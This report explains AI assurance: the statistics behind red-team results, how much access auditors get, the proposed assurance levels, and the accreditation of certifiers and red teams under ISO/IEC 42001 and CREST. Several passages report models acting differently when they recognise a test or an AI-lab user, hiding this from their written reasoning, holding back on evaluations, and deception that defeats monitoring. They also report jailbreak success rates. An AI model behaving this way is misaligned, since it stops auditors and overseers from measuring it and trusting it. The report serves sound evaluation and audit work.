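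Suppose the retest finds no failures in the 300 fresh attempts. If the attempts are independent and the assistant's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 attempts, that chance is 5% when *p* is about 1%, and lower when *p* is higher, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this bound.

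The true failure rate could be zero, but the result is also compatible with one failure in a hundred. At that rate, 10,000 out of a million conversations as difficult as the tests could go wrong. The firm would need about 3,000 clean attempts to lower the upper bound to 0.1%, and even then 1,000 in a million could go wrong.

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 attempts find nothing | Chance that 3,000 attempts find nothing |
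|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | About 1 in 5 million | Almost none |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | Almost none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% |

Clean results are therefore useful, as Kaur argues against critics who dismiss safety tests altogether. After 300 clean attempts, the bank can be confident that the assistant fails less than one time in 20. It has learned almost nothing about a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts, and such a failure could empty a customer's account. To rule out very rare failures, the bank needs other evidence, such as the design of the payment controls.

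The first round's six failures in 300 give a failure rate of 2%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by the Wilson method, runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%. The bank should not tell its board that the rate "is 2%" when it could be more than twice that.

The two rounds together suggest that the fixes worked. If the fixes had made no difference and the six failures had fallen at random among the 600 attempts, the chance of all six landing in the first round would have been only about 1.5%. But this reasoning holds only if the second round was as demanding as the first. If the testers merely reused old attacks that the bank had learned to block, the system could be no better at resisting new ones.

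### Why the sum flatters the assistant

The calculation treats the 300 attempts as independent, but they rarely are. A firm might take 30 basic attacks and reword each one ten times. If the assistant resists one version, it will probably resist the others. Under the standard correction that Kaur describes, even a weak correlation of 0.1 among the versions of each attack reduces the 300 attempts to the equivalent of about 158. The upper bound then rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%.

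Skilled human testing is even harder to count. If an expert sends the assistant 100 messages, choosing each one after reading the last response, Kaur would count that as a single trial, so dividing three by 100 would make no sense. The trial's value depends on how well the expert can tell a dangerous system from an acceptable one.

In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the bank initially thought its assistant was equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, one clean campaign by this team would cut the chance that it was unsafe from 50% to 10%. If the team instead broke 85% of acceptable systems, perhaps because it counted trivial failures, a clean campaign would cut the chance only to 40%, although the team's higher break rate might look more impressive in a sales pitch.

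The bank could get some idea of its testers' ability by planting a known weakness in one copy of the assistant and seeing whether they find it. A clean result is much stronger evidence if the team found the planted weakness. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build reference models with planted weaknesses but almost never report how often their testers find them.

Real criminals choose their attacks, and they can try again. If an attack works once in every 200 tries on average, a firm that makes 300 attempts has a 22% chance of seeing no success, but a criminal who makes 1,000 will almost certainly succeed at least once. An earlier study asked an older model, Llama 2, 160 prohibited questions once each, and it complied with 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues took 50 responses to each question at a more random setting, at least one response complied for 83% of the questions. Part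 of the increase may come from the different setting and grader rather than the repetition. The bank can lock an account after repeated suspicious requests, but the firm needs to test whether that works.

Test cases can also differ from what real people type. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, and found that the test requests were about three times as similar to each other as they were to the real messages. The difference is partly intentional, because ordinary users seldom attack a chatbot. The bank needs to know how the test requests compare with messages from real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. The bank's own fraud records may be the best substitute.

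### Would another team have found the same?

Two good firms could test the same assistant and report quite different results, partly because their testers may receive different instructions. Feffer and colleagues found that the instructions in 228 published exercises and methods ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some defined harm in detail, while others left the definition to the tester.

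Feffer and colleagues then measured how much this matters. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and had an AI model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same AI attacker used each version to launch 100 attacks on each of five models. Of these 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. When the instructions defined the harm, the success rate was 15.1%, compared with 18.7% when they did not. Attacks with medium-length instructions succeeded less often than those with short or long ones. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, not much less than the 1.31 for changing the target model. The main patterns held when the researchers used a more advanced model as the attacker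 or the target.

The study had no human testers, and a single AI model graded the responses. The effects of examples and definitions are less certain than the others, because some of the five original sets had them and others did not, but the sets also differed in other ways. Still, if instructions can change a result this much, the bank should insist on seeing them, because a clean result may be due more to badly written instructions than to the assistant's safety.

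The same tester can get different results from one run to the next. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which AI models tried to break into a computer system whose weaknesses stayed the same. Gemini Flash-Lite, rated the most reliable choice in the study, fully succeeded in 85% of its runs. A customer who paid for one run would therefore have about a one in seven chance of getting an incomplete result. Three independent runs would reduce the chance of missing the full attack every time to about 0.3%. But Gemini Flash-Lite never reused login details it had found, so even repeated runs could miss attacks that move from one service to another.

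A larger budget can also change the result. The AI Security Institute found that AI agents' performance on its tests depended on how much computing power it let them use. A criminal group may be willing to spend more on an attack than the bank spent on testing.

None of these studies compared commercial firms testing the same live product, so the bank has no benchmark for how much two firms' findings should differ. It could hire two firms to test its riskiest system and compare their findings. Common testing methods should eventually help. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported in July that an international network of government AI institutes had completed its first guidance on good practice.

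### When the report expires

The firm tested one version of the assistant, and the bank will soon run a different one. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) argues that red-teaming has to be repeated, especially after a structural change to the system. The firm should therefore give its report an expiry date, perhaps a year after the retest, and list the changes that would make the report expire sooner.

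For the bank, those changes would include a new model, new written instructions for the assistant, a new data source or a new power. Raising the assistant's payment limit from £250 to £5,000 would also count, because each failure could then cost a customer 20 times as much, even though the model would be no easier to fool. Correcting a branch's opening hours would not need a retest.

The American developer might update the model without announcing it, which would be the hardest kind of change for the bank to catch. The bank's contract should therefore require notice of updates and ideally let the bank stay on the old version until a retest is complete. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* recommends contract clauses that oblige suppliers to share information, and continued checks after deployment. It also proposes a standard document for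 each AI system with a place to record red-team results. The bank could keep a similar record and add the attacks its fraud team sees after launch, so that the next testers can start from them.

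## How much access does an AI auditor need, and how sure can it then be?

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim it is checking. To show that a bank's chatbot sometimes leaks customers' names, it only has to use the chatbot. To confirm that the bank tests every update before release, it has to read the test records, compare them with what the bank released, and talk to the staff who ran the tests. Even with extensive access, an auditor can miss something that a client is determined to hide.

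### What the auditor may need to see

The UK government lists five kinds of information an auditor might need, though few audits need all five: the system's requirements, its inputs and outputs (including training data), the algorithm and the model's parameters, records of how staff monitor and change the system, and documents about its management and governance.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses four categories of access to the AI itself. White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor can have a company's training records without its model, or the reverse.

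| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | That certain failures happen, and how often in its tests | Why they happen, and whether customers use the same version |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the model's written reasoning or the probabilities behind its answers | Signs that the model recognised a test or held back | Whether those signals are a reliable guide to the model's behaviour |
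| White-box | The full model, including its weights (the numbers set during training) | What happens inside the model, as far as current methods can tell | What went into the training data, and how the company uses the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, internal documents or versions without safeguards | Whether the company did what it says, and how bad a failure of the safeguards could be | Whether the company handed over everything relevant |

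If a lender's model rejects too many applicants from one district, black-box tests can reveal the pattern. The training data might show that the model learned it from prejudiced loan officers' decisions, and the lender would then know what to fix.

Auditors also need to talk to staff. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He said a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. Staff can explain which documents describe what people really do.

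When Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field in January 2026, most outside evaluators of frontier models had only black-box access and rarely, if ever, saw training data or model internals. Even black-box access was unreliable, because developers sometimes updated a model mid-test, or switched to a weaker one without notice when their servers were busy. The evaluator could then be unsure which model it had tested.

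Models can also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported an experiment that changed the user's apparent identity but kept the tasks the same. Krywko reported that the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason for longer when users seemed to work for AI labs. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones did not, so grey-box access may now be less useful for spotting this problem.

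### Why clients hold back, and what might persuade them

A client may refuse access to protect its trade secrets, or because an auditor that also works for competitors might carry ideas between them. Privacy law can also limit who sees the training data, and export controls can stop foreign nationals from seeing some technical information. According to the UK government, some companies have no established way of recording information about their systems, so they may have nothing useful to give an auditor.

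A secure test environment lets the auditor test a model without taking a copy away, which addresses the developer's fear of theft. It should also hide the tests from the developer, which could otherwise train its model to pass them. AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, have tried this with secure enclaves, areas of a computer that keep data hidden even from the machine's operator. The trials used only small models that were not in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

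Simpler methods are available now. When one company considers buying another, it often appoints a "clean team" to read the confidential files and keeps that team out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An auditor could similarly read sensitive documents at the client's office or on the client's laptops. It could also divide the material among its staff so nobody sees all of it.

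An agreed list of what each type of audit requires would help both sides and make it harder for a client to call a normal request excessive. The UK's assurance consortium is working on one. A bank could write the list into its contract with a supplier before signing, when the bank has the most bargaining power. The UK government also suggests transparency standards such as IEEE 7001, but these bind a supplier only if a law or contract requires them.

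Confidentiality agreements can make the auditor liable for leaks, but they should also protect its right to report that a company refused it access. A financial auditor that can't get enough evidence has to qualify its opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. They also describe how an outside reviewer can make redactions more credible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, read the full version of one safety document and commented publicly on whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable.

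In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much deeper access, with outside evaluators working inside frontier companies. At Anthropic, they would have access similar to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

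Chiodo objected to the redactions and warned that embedded auditors would make friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise the company. Krywko reported that Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This problem is hard to avoid because Chiodo also considers contact with staff essential. Rotating the audit team might reduce the risk, but the team would repeatedly lose what departing members had learned.

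### Legal protection for good-faith testers

A hired red team has its client's written permission, but an independent researcher who probes a public chatbot usually has none and may be breaking the developer's terms of service. The developer could suspend the researcher's account or sue.

Some useful tests are hard to do unless the researcher looks like an ordinary customer. For example, special treatment from the developer would spoil a test of whether it would notice a criminal splitting a harmful task among several accounts.

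Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", which protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account suspensions. To qualify, testers would have to follow published rules, disclose problems responsibly and not misuse sensitive information. Developers could offer much of this protection now through their own terms, as many software companies do for people who report security flaws.

However, a developer can waive only its own rights. In the UK, its promise not to sue would not bind prosecutors enforcing the Computer Misuse Act, although clear permission for a test could mean the access was authorised.

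Hired auditors face a different legal risk, which is that a client whose share price falls after a critical report might sue them. A small firm could therefore sensibly refuse to audit the most dangerous systems. Protecting honest auditors from such lawsuits would help, but overly broad protection might leave people harmed by a negligently audited system with nobody to sue. The paper therefore recommends narrow protection for auditors who follow established good practice.

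### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. A high level does not mean that a company is safe, since auditors at level 3 could conclude with great confidence that the company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
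|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic safeguard failures; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | Possible now |
| 2: moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, test logs, decision records and staff from several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
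| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

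Audits at levels 1 and 2 mainly find mistakes, while those at levels 3 and 4 also look for deliberate deception. At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. At level 2, it relies mostly on evidence it gathers itself, for example by rerunning some of the company's own tests and checking that the model it examined is the one customers use. A company determined to hide a dangerous system could still pass.

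The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the higher levels assumed prompt investment. The boundary between the first two levels is slightly unclear. The paper describes level 1 access as black-box but includes the model's written reasoning and output probabilities, which count as grey-box under its own definitions. A buyer should therefore ask for both the level and a list of what the auditor saw.

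Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they may benefit if companies buy more audits. But the paper is unusually open about what the cheaper audits would miss.

It recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits. Miles Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI, the think tank where he works, planned pilot audits to help the field go "from 0 to 1".

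No completed level 2 audit seems to have been announced by December 2026. One may still have taken place, because contracts often restrict what evaluators can publish, and an evaluator could have done work of that depth without calling it level 2. In September the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* said that AI safety claims still relied entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies had chosen. That is an overstatement, because government institutes also do testing, but it suggests that deep, independent audits had not become normal.

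### True findings that mislead

An auditor can be right about the part of a company it examined and still mislead readers about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error".

Suppose an auditor correctly finds that a bank's customer-service assistant never sends money without the customer's confirmation. The bank's call centre uses another version of the assistant, which can change a customer's address and phone number without confirmation. A criminal could use that version to take over accounts. If the board reads that "the assistant is safe", it will wrongly conclude that the call-centre version is safe too.

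The same error can arise in other ways. The bank might connect the assistant to a new database a month after the audit. Two features might be safe separately but dangerous together, for example if one finds a customer's private documents and the other sends emails. Or the assistant might be secure while transcripts of its conversations are stored on a poorly protected server.

The paper's solution is to audit the whole company, including its other AI systems, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This is expensive, and even a level 2 audit would leave some gaps. As a cheaper precaution, the auditor could list the systems it did not examine and the assumptions behind its conclusions. The bank's board could then see that nobody had checked the call-centre version.

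### When the client bought the model from someone else

Brundage and colleagues wrote their scheme for companies that build frontier models or greatly extend the models' capabilities, not organisations that only use them. They argue that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

By that standard, hardly any hospital or bank that relies on a frontier model could get a fully credible audit today. The standard is reasonable for questions about the model itself, such as whether its developer has hidden a dangerous flaw. But an auditor can answer many of a deployer's questions without the developer's help.

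Suppose a hospital has bought software that looks for strokes on brain scans, and the maker reveals little about how it works. An auditor could run the software on 1,000 past scans from patients whose diagnoses are known and count the strokes it misses. The auditor should choose scans taken after the maker finished training the software, since it might do unusually well on scans used in training. The auditor could also watch how doctors respond to alerts, read incident reports, and check what happens when the software is unavailable at night.

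This auditor would have deep access to the hospital but only black-box access to the software. A single assurance level would hide that difference, so it would be better for the auditor to give a separate confidence level for each conclusion. The auditor might be very sure that doctors review every alert, fairly sure of how often the software misses strokes on this hospital's scanners, and unable to explain why it misses them.

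The hospital has some protection because an approved body should already have examined the maker's clinical evidence. A bank that rents a general-purpose model for its chatbot has no equivalent check to rely on, and is unlikely to persuade a large American developer to open its records for one customer. It may get more access through a joint audit with other banks.

The bank can regularly ask the model the same set of questions to look for unannounced changes. Researchers are developing tools that automate this by comparing "fingerprints" of a model's responses, but it isn't yet clear how reliably these tools detect small changes. They may also miss changes to the instructions or filters around the model.

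### An early framework for other organisations

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed an assurance process for a wider range of organisations than frontier developers. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe a prototype with four parts:

- A table of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the first idea for a system to monitoring it in use.
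- Interview questions for everyone involved, including leaders, developers, users and the people the system affects.
- A scoring guide that rates both the team's working methods and the results, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".
- A template for the final report, with an overall grade and recommendations.

One of the four overall grades is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This is useful, since a client that withholds information can't get a good grade just because the assessor found nothing wrong.

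The researchers tried the process on two systems. One was a tool for labelling business documents at a large private company, where they interviewed four employees. The other was a tool that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, where they interviewed seven people. They also showed the framework to six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance.

The interviews uncovered problems that testing the software alone would probably have missed. Managers had pushed for the document tool partly to show that the company was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. The team had not consulted the intended users enough, and one designer said the team had built "something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people seeking help but had no way to find out.

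Staff turnover made some questions hard to answer, because three successive teams had worked on the housing tool and people struggled to remember much earlier decisions. An auditor who arrives late may therefore be allowed to interview everybody and still find that nobody knows why the team made an important choice.

The test shows that the questions can reveal problems, but it provides very little evidence about whether the framework produces accurate grades or better AI. The researchers did not collect data, models or documents from either system, so they tested only the part of the framework that relies on interviews. By their own grading scale, they arguably had inadequate access. The company had already retired the document tool, so they could not see whether advice would have improved it.

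The trial was not very independent either. The researchers tested their own framework, and had used interviews about the document tool to help design the scoring guide. They found the experts partly through their professional contacts. They did not interview anyone seeking housing or compare the framework with another method. The accounting firm PwC, which has sold AI testing, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work, alongside public funding. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they need longer and larger studies.

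Three of the experts also said the framework needed changes for organisations that use another company's model, as some banks and hospitals do. These were changes such as adding a role for the people who integrate the model, or replacing the stages that cover building one.

### Is deep access too risky or too expensive?

Developers can reasonably object that each extra person with access to a model's weights adds a possible route for theft. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers under controlled conditions.

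The comparison works well for documents and interviews, but less well for weights. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, whereas stealing a manufacturer's accounts doesn't enable anyone to make its products. One possible answer is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way for a company to prove something about its model without revealing the model. These proofs still take too much computing power for large-scale use. The objection therefore remains strong at levels 3 and 4, which the paper says are not yet feasible.

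Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers than for start-ups. A $600,000 level 1 audit would cost even the smallest company covered by the Illinois audit law only about 0.1% of its annual revenue, but a start-up might abandon a product rather than pay that much. Automation could make audits cheaper, but auditors may need more computing power as models become more dangerous, which could cancel out the savings.

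For most deployers, the access an auditor needs carries less risk. A hospital that uses stroke software needs to provide suitable scans with the patients' names removed, a record of software updates, and a few hours with the doctors who use the software. It doesn't need to provide the software's weights, which it usually doesn't have.

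## What standards and accreditation can show that an assurance firm is competent?

Accreditation can show that a firm has the staff, methods and independence for one kind of AI assurance. In the UK, the best-developed kind is auditing AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, for which UKAS has accredited at least five certification bodies. Security firms that red-team AI systems can apply for a separate accreditation from CREST, an industry body. No scheme covers AI assurance as a whole, so a firm that specialises in measuring bias in lending models may do excellent work and still have no suitable accreditation to apply for.

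### The government's three routes

The UK government's 2025 roadmap considered three ways to show customers that an assurance provider does good work.

| Route | What earns the mark | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | An individual assessor | Customers can see that a firm employs qualified people | The profession needs courses, and agreement on what it covers |
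| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different firms' work becomes more consistent | It is slow and costly, and methods are still changing |
| Accreditation | A firm | UKAS's mark is already well known, and recognised abroad | Few AI standards exist for UKAS to use |

Professionalisation can mean certification, where people develop and prove their knowledge of a subject, or registration, where an authority checks their existing skills and experience against professional standards. The government's model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a general standard of competence for cyber security staff and recognises specialisms.

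The government put individuals first because it thought the market was too young for the other routes. Assurance firms offer such different services that one set of requirements would not fit them all. Certifying a process could also suggest that experts agree on the best method when they don't. The roadmap cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. The survey found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms stayed out because of the cost. A red-teaming firm that changes its methods every few weeks would struggle to keep such a certificate up to date.

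There is a good case against this order. The lack of agreed methods is a problem for individual certificates too, because an examiner must know what a good bias audit looks like to mark a candidate's answer. Individual assessors also have limited control over their work, since their employer sets the price and the number of days and decides whether a colleague reviews the report. An assessment of the firm can cover all of these decisions.

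Competence may also belong to a team more than to any one person. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), better known as ISO/IEC 42006, states that one person may not have all the skills an audit needs. It calls for the certification body to appoint a group whose members together have those skills.

Since the roadmap was published, accreditation has advanced faster than the work of building the profession. UKAS granted its first accreditation for AI management systems within eleven weeks, while the consortium writing the profession's code and skills framework took nine months to start. But UKAS had begun its project earlier, and it was accrediting firms for a single service that already had a standard. Although the government was probably right that nobody could have accredited the whole industry in 2025,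 it could have pushed harder for accreditation in the few areas that were ready.

The roadmap is also not entirely consistent. It says that professionalisation has the greatest near-term potential, but later says that accredited certification of management systems may be the most feasible way to improve assurance firms soon. A certification body would check that an assurance firm runs its own business in an orderly way. That would help customers who worry about lost records or unreviewed reports, but a firm could pass the check while consistently using a poor test method.

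### Three standards behind one certificate

An accredited certificate for an AI management system depends on three standards, each of which applies to a different organisation or task. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* describes how they work together.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the client, which may build AI, sell it or only use it. The client needs an AI policy, clear responsibilities, a way of assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits, and a process for fixing what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and the testing of AI systems. The client can leave out controls that do not apply to it, but must explain its choices in a statement of applicability.

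ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general rules on impartiality, competence and procedure for any body that certifies management systems, whether for quality, food safety or information security. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for bodies that certify AI management systems. UKAS uses both standards to decide whether to accredit a certification body.

The AI rules are fairly specific about who may audit. Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor needs:

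- Education or professional training equivalent to university level.
- Four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems.
- At least 24 hours of training that covers auditing AI management systems.
- Recent experience of auditing management systems, either ten days of audits or three complete ones.

One year of AI-related work is not much for someone who may have to question a company's machine-learning engineers. The standard partly makes up for this by requiring the team as a whole to have wider knowledge, including of algorithms, bias, data quality and the client's industry. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to the part of the management system that failed.

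Team leaders normally need experience of audits under an auditor who has done at least three against ISO/IEC 42001. Few such auditors existed in 2025, so for a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication, experience of three information security audits is accepted instead. A client could therefore still get a lead auditor who has never taken part in an AI audit, and could reasonably ask whether this is the case.

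The certification body must not outsource the audit or advise its AI certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It may check whether a client is ready before the audit, as long as it does not recommend particular solutions.

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, illustrates how an accreditor starts its work. For each clause of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006, the applicant has to name the procedure that meets it, and the board's assessors mark the answer yes or no and comment. This review can show that the procedures exist on paper, but the accreditor has to watch an audit to find out whether auditors follow them. During its own project, UKAS observed audits in the UK, the US, China and India, and hired technical specialists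 to help.

### How a certification audit runs

Suppose a company in Cardiff that sells six AI products to help insurers handle claims wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The company and the certification body first agree which offices, activities and AI systems the certificate will cover. The certification body then uses binding rules in ISO/IEC 42006 to work out how long the audit should take. Without such rules, a certification body could win customers by promising an implausibly quick audit.

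Before the audit, the certification body has to ask the company whether any records, source code or raw data will be off limits. If it can't audit adequately without them, it must tell the company that the audit cannot go ahead until the two agree on access. Most other AI assessors have no such rule to rely on when a client withholds something.

The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors review the company's documents, including its AI policy, risk assessments, statement of applicability and internal audits. They check whether the company understands the standard and is ready for the main audit. If the company has never assessed how its products affect people making claims, it will have to do so before going further.

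In stage 2, the auditors usually visit the company to find out whether staff do what the documents describe. The Cardiff company's policy might require a bias check before each product launch. The auditors could pick two of the six products, ask for the records of those checks, and talk to the engineers who did them. If one product went on sale without a check, the auditors would record a nonconformity. If a nonconformity is serious, the certification body can't issue the certificate until it has seen that the company has corrected the problem.

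The auditors recommend a result, but someone who did not take part in the audit decides. The certificate normally lasts three years, though the certification body can suspend or withdraw it sooner. The body does a surveillance audit of part of the system at least once each calendar year, and a fuller audit before renewing the certificate.

The auditors don't have to run any of the company's models. They may look at test results to see whether the company follows its own testing process, and an experienced auditor will notice if the tests are weak. But this kind of audit relies on samples, so four of the six products might not be examined closely in the first year.

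### Which certification bodies has UKAS accredited?

BSI was the first to receive this accreditation from UKAS, and announced it on 17 November (BSI, 2025). UKAS says it assessed BSI's technical capability and management system during and after the pilot before granting the accreditation.

Two months earlier, UKAS had named seven certification bodies that were close to completing the process: Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TUV UK. Another 12 organisations were working on applications in September 2025. At least five of the seven have since obtained accreditation. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation in March, and LRQA has announced its own. UKAS publishes a schedule of what each organisation's accreditation covers. TUV UK's schedule included AI management systems by 8 June 2026, and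 NQA's did by 30 October. UKAS has ended the pilot and now handles applications as part of its normal work.

Intertek's case shows why buyers should check the schedule. The one UKAS issued to Intertek on 30 October 2026 does not include AI management systems, although Intertek was in the first group. Intertek (2025) had already announced accreditation for the same work from JAS-ANZ, the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand. An Intertek certificate can therefore be accredited without UKAS's involvement. CertCheck covers UKAS-accredited certificates and might not show it, so the buyer should check with the accreditation body whose symbol appears on the certificate.

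Some British companies had accredited certificates before UKAS had accredited anyone. In June 2025, SGS issued a certificate to a British cyber security company under American accreditation, according to SGS's *Brookcourt Solutions Receives One of the UK's First ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management* (2025). This was a few weeks before the final version of ISO/IEC 42006, which sets AI-specific rules for auditors, came out. Certificates issued before then may still be sound.

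Certification bodies had probably been issuing unaccredited certificates too, because UKAS's 2025 *Second call for expression of interest* asked applicants how many they had issued and in which countries. A certification body that is now accredited may have issued some of its older certificates without accreditation, so its name on a certificate does not show that the certificate is accredited.

UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for NQA also gives buyers little detail about NQA's AI expertise. For quality management, it lists the industries in which NQA may certify companies, from agriculture to social services, but for AI it lists only the roles of developer, producer, provider and user. ISO/IEC 42006 requires NQA to find auditors who understand each client's technology and business, but a hospital can't tell from the schedule whether NQA has anyone who knows medical imaging. The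 hospital's supplier could ask NQA about the audit team's relevant experience before signing a contract.

Certification bodies also increasingly use AI in their own work. UKAS's *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) introduces two bulletins to help them, but adds no new accreditation requirements. If an auditor uses a language model to summarise a client's records and the summary leaves out a failed test, the certification body is still responsible under the existing rules on competence and evidence.

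### Certificates for people

In 2025 the government found that none of the existing certificates in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. PECB (2026), an international company that trains and certifies professionals, has since announced that UKAS had accredited two of its schemes on 18 August. The Lead Implementer certificate is for people who set up AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, and the Lead Auditor certificate is for people who audit them.

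PECB had to meet ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for organisations that certify people. Such an organisation must define the competence that a certificate represents, assess candidates fairly and consistently, and manage threats to its impartiality. The impartiality requirement matters for PECB because it also sells training through more than 2,600 partners. UKAS's accreditation covers the certification schemes, so it does not guarantee any particular trainer's course.

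PECB describes itself as the first body UKAS has accredited to certify people "implementing and auditing AI systems", but the certificates cover AI *management* systems, which is a narrower subject. A certified Lead Auditor should know how to examine a lender's records of its fairness tests, but may never have run such a test. The certificate alone doesn't qualify someone to audit for an accredited certification body, because ISO/IEC 42006 also requires years of work experience.

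One certificate is unlikely to cover every auditor, partly because auditing roles require different skills. According to research with the Alan Turing Institute for the UK government, all of these roles need knowledge of risks and how to reduce them, law and ethics, and the client's industry. Governance auditors also need more leadership and strategic skills, because they have to question senior managers about how an organisation runs. Technical assessors need a deeper understanding of complex AI systems.

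The research also found that Britain's occupational standards, which describe the skills that jobs require, already include the skills that AI auditors need. But they do not mention AI assurance or audit, or describe how to combine those skills. Someone could take an AI governance course from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, then courses in data science and internal audit, and still not know which jobs they had qualified for.

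A Lead Auditor certificate suits the governance side of this work. There is no UKAS-accredited equivalent for technical assessors. An employer hiring someone to test a credit-scoring model would learn more by giving candidates a flawed model and asking them to find the problem.

### Accreditation for red teams

In August 2026, CREST launched its Security Testing of AI accreditation for companies that test systems built on generative AI, such as a bank's customer-service assistant. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that CREST examines a firm's technical expertise, the competence of its testers, its methods and tools, its quality controls, and the evidence for its conclusions. The firm must already have CREST's accreditation for conventional penetration testing or apply for both together. According to Compare the Cloud, companies outside CREST's membership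 can apply.

Requiring a background in penetration testing makes sense, because many attacks on an AI system end up reaching an ordinary database or payment service. But it could exclude a small firm of machine-learning specialists who are skilled at manipulating models but have never tested a corporate network. The firm would have to build a penetration-testing business to get the mark, or work under a firm that already has it.

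CREST uses "accreditation" differently from UKAS. It is an industry body that writes its own standards and assesses firms against them, without the usual involvement of a national accreditor. It developed the AI standard with its members, who know the work well but have an interest in requirements they can meet. A buyer could ask CREST whether applicants must find planted weaknesses in a test system.

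The August scheme is easily confused with AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, which CREST launched four weeks earlier, in July. The July scheme covers how testers use AI themselves. Simpson (2026) explains that it adds requirements on governance, oversight and transparency to CREST's general rules for companies, and a new annex to its penetration testing standard.

| The job | Relevant CREST accreditation |
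|---|---|
| An AI agent looks for weaknesses in a hospital's ordinary website | AI-Enabled Penetration Testing (July) |
| Human testers try to trick the hospital's chatbot | Security Testing of AI (August) |
| An AI agent attacks the hospital's chatbot | Both |

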